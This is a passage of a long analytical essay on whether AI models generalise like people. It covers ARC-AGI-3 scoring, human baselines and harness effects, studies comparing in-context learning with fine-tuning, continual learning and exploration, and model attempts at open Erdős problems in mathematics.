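The series began with the puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, which the foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Scores improved little until 2024, when one entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for those in the first version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

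The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours in its written reasoning, such as green for 3. The prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the colour code, so the model had probably learned the code in training. Like the design choice copied in Claude's compiler, its use of the code is evidence of familiarity whether or not the model succeeds at the task.

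For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 of the games. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half are for a competition, and the other half, called the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models.

### Playing a game

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later ones require players to combine what they have learned. The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on things people understand from early childhood, such as solid objects, simple shapes, gravity and characters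 with goals. Both people and models learn which actions are available and get the same short instruction, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

Suppose a level shows a blue square, some grey walls and a yellow ring. The player presses four keys, which move the square up, down, left and right, back to where it started. The fifth key turns it red. The player guesses that the square has to reach the ring and takes it there in eight moves, but nothing happens. The player then guesses that the colours have to match. Two more presses of the fifth key turn the square yellow, and the level ends after 15 actions.

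Someone who already knew the rules would have needed 11 actions, eight to reach the ring and three to change the colour. The player used the other four to explore. On the next level, the ring might be behind a wall that only red squares can cross, and the player would have to plan where to change colour. The technical report divides the skills involved into exploration, modelling (predicting what an action will do), setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it.

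In at least one similar game, most of the difficulty was finding the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) compares two runs by Google's Gemini. Gemini beat seven of eight levels in 1,558 steps when given the rules and two in 1,039 steps without them, though it might have got further if the second run had been as long as the first.

### From actions to a score

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes, not on how long it thinks:

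1. For each level that the model completes, divide the number of actions a reference human player took by the number the model took.
2. Square the result. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the model earns 1% for that level.
3. Cap the ratio. At launch the cap was 1. Since April 2026 it has been 1.15, so an efficient level can make up for a slightly inefficient one.
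4. Average the levels of each game, giving level 2 twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on. Levels the model does not complete earn nothing, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

For a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, and the scores come out like this:

| Levels completed | Actions compared with the reference player | Score for the game |
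|---|---|---|
| All six | The same number | 100% |
| All six | Twice as many | 25% |
| All six | Four times as many | 6% |
| The first three | The same number | 29% |

A player who finishes the game in twice as many actions as the reference player scores less than one who gets stuck halfway.

About ten people try each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the median player as the reference, so the reference player can be a different person on each level. If only four of the ten finish a level, the standard is a typical performance among those four.

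### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games, a figure that follows from how the games were selected. According to the technical report, a game qualified for the collection if at least two people, playing independently, finished every level, so the figure does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them. The testers were 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games. Games that too few people finished went back to the developers for revision, and only 135 games are in the final collection.

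ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists published replays of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of these attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. In ka59, three of ten people finished and three others completed no levels. Many of the failures came late in a game. In bp35, for example, at least eight of the twelve people who failed had completed six or more of the nine levels.

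OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, but Alberto's July newsletter essay, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that humans reliably score over 90%. The private games are harder for both people and models, so the average human score on those may be below 48%.

Some of the testers could probably have done better. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard game and trying another. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but the 42% success rate still reflects patience as well as ability.

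If most attempts by ordinary people fail, a high score may not be a sensible threshold for human-level intelligence. ARC Prize replies that it claims only that people can solve every game without training, and that at least five of the ten or so testers typically did. In 16 of the 25 public games, at least five testers succeeded. But a score of 100% requires beating every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median successful player, which is a much higher standard than one person's ordinary performance.

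### Objections to the scoring

Critics have objected that squaring the ratio makes models look worse than they are. The foundation answers that without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the full score, and near-human play would be hard to distinguish from clearly worse play. Squaring also penalises models that try actions at random until something works.

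The best models at launch in March scored low because they failed early in the games, not because squaring penalized inefficient play. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the reference number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4%, even after squaring. A model with an overall score of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted as in the score. In a six-level game, the first two levels alone carry a seventh of the weight.

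The choice of reference player was also controversial. At launch, it was the second-best tester on each level. After people submitted nearly a million results on the public games, ARC Prize found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. It therefore switched to the median player in April. At the same time, it raised the cap on the ratio, because someone who easily beat the human standard on nearly every level could still score below 100% after one poor level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

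Another problem is that the score ignores thinking. A model can write thousands of words before each move without lowering its score, while the testers had about 20 minutes per game and no reason to save moves, since their bonus was for finishing. The foundation chose to count actions because they can be compared directly between people and machines. But the model cost much more per game than the testers did. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, compared with around $15 to $20 a game for the testers, who tried about nine games per session.

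### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows the best scores the foundation verified on the semi-private games at successive dates. For March, it gives the score recalculated under the April rules.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
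| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the Standard harness as one in which a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

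Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists scores of 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. The GPT-6 score it lists is from the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning, so these scores may also come from runs with preserved reasoning.

Some new models still scored low on the games. In the same two months, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6%. Inkling had solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about two percentage points less than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet scored 72.4% on the games. Like the coding agents that were nearly equal in Python and far apart in Brainfuck, the two models differed much more on the less familiar test.

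### How much was memory

OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had played so badly when it had reportedly solved open problems in mathematics. The foundation's software at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. This left the model with only its past moves and brief notes about them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, there was room for only about 42 screens.

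When OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The testers in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, so the new settings made the comparison with people fairer in this respect. The foundation responded that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation began publishing results from both harnesses.

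In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% with reasoning set to medium and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. A model that loses its earlier reasoning probably has to reconstruct the game before each move, which it does better with more time to think. Preserving the reasoning leaves less to reconstruct, so the extra time matters less.

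The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing that human-level AI had arrived based on the 99.9% score. That score should not be compared with earlier ones from the Standard harness, but the Provider Adapter gives a model no information about the games. It only returns the model's own earlier thoughts, which would be of little use if the model had understood nothing.

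Memory also cannot explain most of the rise to 62.7%, because Astra reached that score without preserved reasoning. The conditions for that comparison did change once, when the foundation rewrote the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces the foundation's announcement of the change, which also says it would not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with the new prompt, so the change was not enough by itself to produce scores like those of July and September.

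### Harnesses with built-in strategies

A harness can give a model a method as well as memory. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. The foundation reports that such harnesses targeted three public games, and that it then tested them on public games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

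The foundation concludes that success with a hand-built harness on known games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It therefore excludes such harnesses from its official scores, which are meant to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineers'. But tr87 was not one of the three games the foundation names as targets. If the researchers had not seen tr87 either, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which was the public game that the smallest share of people finished. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Opus 4.6 evidently could read the screen and choose good moves in tr87, even though it scored zero without help.

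Hand-built strategies do not always help. Entrants in the foundation's 2026 competition use small models that anyone can download. The winners of the first milestone prize had their model write and run Python as it played, and they told ARC Prize that it played worse with tools they had designed for it than when it improvised. Another prizewinner found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

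Scores on the public games are also weak evidence because a program can get 100% on them by replaying human moves, as one released by the foundation does. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) cites several newer harnesses that do well on these games, but their developers could study the games in advance.

### Practice on similar games

Developers could also have trained their models on games like these. The format and 25 examples were public, so a developer could have generated thousands of imitations without seeing the private games. If they did, the foundation's explanation of how models mastered its earlier puzzles would also apply to the games.

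The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became known. It also describes a test by Guanghan Ning using Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but improved far less on Witness. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another that combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

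Greg Kamradt, a co-creator of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though smaller than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

The model stated the rules before making any move that could have revealed them. This is good evidence that it had encountered something similar, but only for a single puzzle. People also bring experience to new games. Many of the testers had presumably played video games, and a person who had never seen one might take longer to guess that pressing a key moves a square.

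### Learning during the game

If practice had taught a model only how to play particular games, it would not have helped with private games that have different rules. But practice could also have taught the model which kinds of rules to expect and how to test them. Experienced human players are quick in large part because they have this general knowledge. A model that has this knowledge must still work out, in context, which rules apply to a new game.

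The foundation's descriptions of how the models played fit this account. Opus 5 translated one kind of task into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the screen and planning its moves. What a model writes doesn't prove how it chooses its actions, but a wrong rule would usually have led to wasted moves, and Astra wasted fewer than most people.

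This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models always need more experience than people to learn a task. During the game, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on nearly every level. But Chollet's measure of intelligence also counts prior knowledge against the learner, and Astra could easily do worse than people by that measure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it had practised on.

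The many replays also show only part of how people solve the games, because they record each move but not the reason for it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. Researchers could use such recordings to compare when a person and a model first state the correct rule, and what each tries after a wrong guess.

### The claims made at launch

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, its creators took the scores below 1% as a sign of how far models were from human adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, inferred from results on preview games that even models good at static puzzles could not learn on their own. Models also scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which the survey attributed to fundamental limits in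 combining known operations.

Both inferences treated a low score as evidence of a missing ability, but within months new models scored highly on both tests. The point at which models break down moved outwards very quickly, which favours a difference in degree under the scale and data criterion set out earlier. The low scores may also have understated what the March models could do, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with its reasoning preserved would show how much of the original gap was due to memory.

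The technical report also claimed that a model's ability to reason depends on how well its training covered the subject, whereas human reasoning does not have this limit. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would be expected under this claim if developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, but it is strong evidence against the claim if they did not. The developers have not published their training data, so the scores alone cannot show whether the claim is true.

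ARC Prize regards Astra as real progress towards generalisation but does not call it a human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite endings and a narrow format, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. To test how far the skill extends, researchers could write games in a quite different format after the models' training has ended, perhaps with sound or text instead of a coloured grid, or with rules that change during play. Both first-time human players and models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 could then play these new games. If the models fell back to a few per cent while people did about as well as before, practice on similar games would better explain the models' earlier success. If both kept most of their performance, the models would have learned something more general about approaching unfamiliar games.

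## Learning something new and keeping it

GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of each game in context, without any change to its weights. A person who had played would probably still remember something about the game a week later. The claim that people and models both improve with experience therefore covers at least two processes. In-context learning is quick but temporary. What a model learns through fine-tuning lasts, but the model may be unable to use it, or may lose something it knew before.

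### An invented ranking of chess players

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, the Stanford psychologists Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and models the same invented rankings to learn, which ordered five famous Americans by their skill at chess. Three presidents came first, third and fifth, with Einstein and Presley between them.

Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" or "Lincoln is worse at chess than Einstein", and answered true or false. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order, so learners who practised these two statements never saw one that began with Einstein and ended with Lincoln.

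The 72 people went through eight such statements twenty times, with feedback after each answer. They then judged 40 statements without feedback. Eight were ones they had practised, eight reversed the order of the names, and 24 compared people who were not neighbours. To judge these 24, a learner had to combine several practised statements and reverse at least one. The researchers also fine-tuned three models, DeepSeek 67B and two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, on the same eight statements.

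People got 90% of the test right when Einstein ranked above Presley, the order most of us would expect, and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. The fine-tuned models got 79% and 73%, on a test where guessing would get 50%. The practised statements, which made up a fifth of the test, raised the models' scores. The models got all of these right, so their accuracy on the new statements was only about 73% and 66%. On reversed statements the models did no better than chance, so their retained performance was zero.

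The human averages leave out the 18 of 72 people who got fewer than 80% of the statements right in the last four rounds of practice. Every fine-tuned model had learned all eight. Leaving these people out makes sense for studying what learners can infer from facts they know, but it means the averages describe only the people who learned successfully.

Fine-tuning had made the right answer more likely after eight strings of words, but nothing in the training required the models to connect those strings. Most of the people had connected them. Of the 54 who remained, 37 reported having the ranking clearly in mind during the test. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than the other 17 and answered faster, especially when a statement required several steps. Han and McClelland conclude that these people had turned the separate statements into a list without being told to. This conclusion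 rests partly on self-report, but the speed of the answers supports it, since reading two positions off a list takes about the same time however far apart they are.

The researchers also tried in-context learning, with five rounds of practice statements and answers in the input. The models passed 90% on the practised statements within two rounds, compared with ten rounds for people and 35 for fine-tuning. On the new statements, in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning but still fell short of people, even when the models reasoned in writing first.

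Llama 3.1 matched people only after the researchers had prepared the material for it. When they put the whole ranking on a single line of its input, it was nearly perfect, like the people who had a list in mind. When they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, it did about as well as the people who had no list. The model could evidently do the reasoning, but it had not picked out or reorganised what it needed from fifty statements, which many people had done unprompted. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, however, and a current reasoning model might well write out the ranking for itself.

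### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others described what they called the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that goes from B to A. For example, a model trained on a sentence that names a man's mother may not be able to name her son. It usually can if the same sentence is in its input.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on the same material. Some of it came from Berglund's original experiment, which used fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Sentences about one group of celebrities always put the name before the description, while those about another group used both orders. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the descriptions of the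 first group and scored its choice among four names.

Guessing would get 25% right. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, while the same model with all the sentences in its input was nearly perfect. The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it had learned to always prefer names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. The early networks that had only seen "jump" on its own made a similar mistake. They learned where a word usually appeared and treated this as a rule.

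To remedy this, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training sentences in its input and write down rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. They then fine-tuned on both the original sentences and these additions. Accuracy on the reversed celebrities rose to about the level of in-context learning, and in several other tests the augmented fine-tuning did better.

The advantage of in-context learning was not universal:

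- It was smaller when the sentences used invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- A smaller version of Gemini did worse in context than with ordinary fine-tuning on some tests.
- Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge, in this case 110 categories of animals and objects under made-up names.
- When the training material gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, learning in context hardly helped with the inferences that followed.

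In a preliminary experiment, the researchers taught Gemini an invented procedure that resembles differentiation in calculus. Gemini did about as well on rule combinations missing from the training examples as on new examples of familiar combinations. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles almost always failed on combinations missing from their training, but Gemini had already learned from a lot of ordinary mathematics.

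The remedy adds no outside facts. A model works out what the sentences imply, and training then makes the implications easier to use, much as the people in the Stanford experiment worked out a ranking and used it later. Unlike those people, the model needed engineers to arrange this step. If we consider only fine-tuning on bare statements, the reversal curse looks like a difference in kind by the tests set out earlier, because the models learned the statements perfectly and still answered reversed questions at chance or worse. It no longer looks like one once the same model can write its own additional training examples.

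People do not always reverse what they learn either. Han and McClelland note that psychologists have long studied how well people recall learned pairs in reverse, and most people who can recite the alphabet fluently would struggle to recite it from Z to A.

### One fact after another

A person at work has to learn new things without losing what they learned earlier, which researchers call continual learning. Neural networks have had trouble with it since the 1980s because training on new material can overwrite what they learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

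An overall score can hide such losses. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) therefore divides any change in accuracy into acquisition and forgetting, measured on the same questions. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly before training. If it then gets 15 more right but loses 5 of the original 60, its score rises to 70 even though it now gets one-twelfth of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong.

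O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one at a time. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions required more than reciting it, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is cold enough to melt it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses indirect questions for the same purpose. After training a model on reports of events in 2025, it asks, for instance, which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

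The researchers wrote each fact into the weights either by repeating a single statement of it in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rephrasings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

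Surprisingly, how the model had learned a fact made little difference to whether it kept it. What mattered was how it learned the next ten:

| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Forgotten facts had not necessarily disappeared from the weights. In the repeated-statement runs, O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts on which the model now failed every question. Learning such a fact had raised the model's log-probability for a plain statement of it, and typically 69% of that rise remained. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. This resembles what happened to Saariluoma's chess players, who practised one short solution and then overlooked another. But O'Neill and colleagues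 did not show that the model could recover the old facts, so the comparison may be too generous to the model.

Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, which may explain part of the forgetting. The model was small, its written reasoning was switched off, and nobody tested people on the same twenty facts, though they would surely have forgotten some too. Even so, after learning twenty simple facts one by one, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about the first nineteen. An employee who learns on the job for years retains far more than that. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call current methods promising but say fundamental problems remain in integrating new knowledge.

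Developers can avoid forgetting by leaving a model's weights unchanged and letting it keep written notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this on 97 tasks that required knowledge the model lacked. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes drawn from experience, and 17.0% with notes drawn from instruction. With notes accumulated from another model, Anthropic's Sonnet, it succeeded in 28.9%. Mistral Large's weights were the same throughout, so the improvement depended on what the notes contained. The model was still not dependable. Without notes, it solved three of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, and neither kind of its own notes raised that number.

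### Choosing what to learn

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the material, but people usually have to decide for themselves what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models make that choice.

The task was a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions, then chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to use as they liked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model. The models' input included a written record of their earlier turns, whereas people had to remember theirs.

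| Player | Success during the free turns | Test on the six familiar potions | Test on the two new potions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Centaur, fine-tuned on psychology experiments | 26% | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5 did well during the free turns and poorly afterward because it had learned few of the recipes, not because it forgot them. Success during the free turns counts only the potions a player chose to brew, and GPT-5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time. Its median score on the familiar potions was 17%, or one in six, which is what a player would get by knowing a single recipe. The instructions gave no reward for learning the others, so repeating a success was reasonable, but people explored anyway.

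GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning. When Molinaro and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its score on the familiar potions rose only to 32%.

At least half of the people, and at least half of the runs of every model, got none of the new potions right. Guessing would succeed about 8% of the time for a recipe with two ingredients and 4% for one with four, so only the human average is clearly above chance. Neither Gemini's average nor Qwen3's differed significantly from the human average, so there is little basis for singling out Gemini as close to human on this part of the test.

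Gemini had learned practically all the recipes from which a player could infer the new ones, and people knew only about two-thirds of them, yet people inferred more of the new recipes. The difference is small and both scores are low, but it is in the direction the critics would predict.

### Training a model to explore

GPT-5's habit of repeating one success might be a product of its training, since ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the current attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what the reward covers. Their method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at each task during training. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The credit for the first attempt is:

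credit = reward now + 0.6 × reward on the second attempt + 0.36 × reward on the third

Ordinary training gives no reward for a failed first attempt. Here the model gets 0.6 of the reward for a failed first attempt if its second succeeds, so training favours failures that reveal something useful.

The effect appears in Minesweeper, where players uncover squares and deduce which ones hide mines. Qwen3-4B won 44% of games on the first attempt when trained with LaMer and 52% after the best ordinary training. Within three attempts, the LaMer version won 74% and the other won 55%.

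Jiang and colleagues then tested whether exploring would help with tasks of a new type. They used ALFWorld, a simulation in which a model does household chores by typing commands. They trained the model on four types of chore, including heating things and putting them away, and kept the other two types for testing.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average on the four practised types | Cooling an object (new) | Moving two objects (new) |
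|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 60% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 94% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

The drop on new types of chore overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. Those chores were probably harder, because the model did worse on them even before training, when it had practised none of the six types. They also weren't entirely unfamiliar, since cooling something and putting it away is much like heating something and putting it away. Within these limits, learning to explore carried over to tasks outside the training set more than ordinary training did.

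LaMer changes the model's weights only during training. At test time, everything the model learns about a task is in its input, as with the notes in ARC-AGI-3. In Minesweeper and two other environments, the model did better when its input included only its reflections than when it also included a full record of earlier attempts. Similarly, in the Stanford experiment, Llama 3.1 did much better when one line stated the ranking than when it had to work the ranking out from fifty statements.

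### How much experience each learner needs

Sutskever complains that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by age thirteen. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1, one of the models in the Stanford experiment, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as the child heard.

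The ratio is real, but it compares different things. A thirteen-year-old has also spent years seeing, touching and talking to people who answer back, which a word count doesn't capture. Llama has learned far more than a thirteen-year-old about law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages. Comparing their efficiency requires holding the skill constant, for example by measuring how much text a network needs before it handles grammar as well as a child does.

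Sutskever's other example is that a teenager can learn to drive within hours. The usual reply is that the teenager does not start from nothing. By sixteen, someone awake for fourteen hours a day has had about 80,000 hours of practice at seeing and moving. They also inherit an evolved visual system, as Sutskever accepts.

The size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit through evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome therefore cannot contain anything like the store of facts in such a model. It could still specify a very good method of learning, because a method may take little space to write down. But Sutskever thinks people have a good inherited method of learning and models lack one. Appealing to evolution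 explains where that human advantage came from, but does not show that there is none.

Nobody can directly test whether evolution and childhood experience explain how efficiently people learn, since everyone inherits the results of evolution and no complete record exists of what any child has seen and heard. Researchers can test parts of this explanation by training networks on as much text as a child hears, or by giving a network useful starting assumptions and measuring how much faster it learns. Lake and Baroni's transformer, for example, learned a new invented language about as well as people did, but only after practising on many others. Earlier learning can therefore produce humanlike efficiency in a network, at least within a narrow family of tasks.

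The opposite approach, which the Stanford experiment took, is to accept that adults and pretrained models already know a great deal, and to measure only what each needs from then on. To pass 90% on the same eight statements, models took two rounds with in-context learning and 35 with fine-tuning, while people took ten. In this case, models learned faster than people when the statements stayed in the input, but more slowly when they had to keep what they learned after the statements were gone.

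## Proofs of open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics look like a clean test of how far models can go beyond their training distribution. The psychologists who taught models an invented ranking of chess players knew the right answers, but nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model that finds a proof can't have copied it from its training data.

### Unknown answers and known methods

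Open problems are an imperfect test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because the training data may contain all the methods a solution needs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in describing a spectrum of solutions. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that already exists in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in a way that can count as genuine research. They warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

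Experts can take a while to place a solution on this spectrum. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Experts then read the nearly 250 pages of proofs and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results could still be new, but the model had started closer to them than the announcement suggested.

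### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, where 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A person who solved any one of them would get a paper in a high-level journal. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, turned the conjectures into a test.

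Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no human help or internet access, but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

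| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
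| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, and the other four models failed at both. The repeated successes make it unlikely that Astra's lead of two problems to none was luck. Under the scale and data test set out earlier, a newer model's success where older ones fail is evidence for a difference in degree.

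Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

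### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release. Bloom chose the list beforehand, so OpenAI could not have picked the problems to suit its results. The page counts solutions from anyone, at any cost, so 17 out of 68 is not a success rate for any one model.

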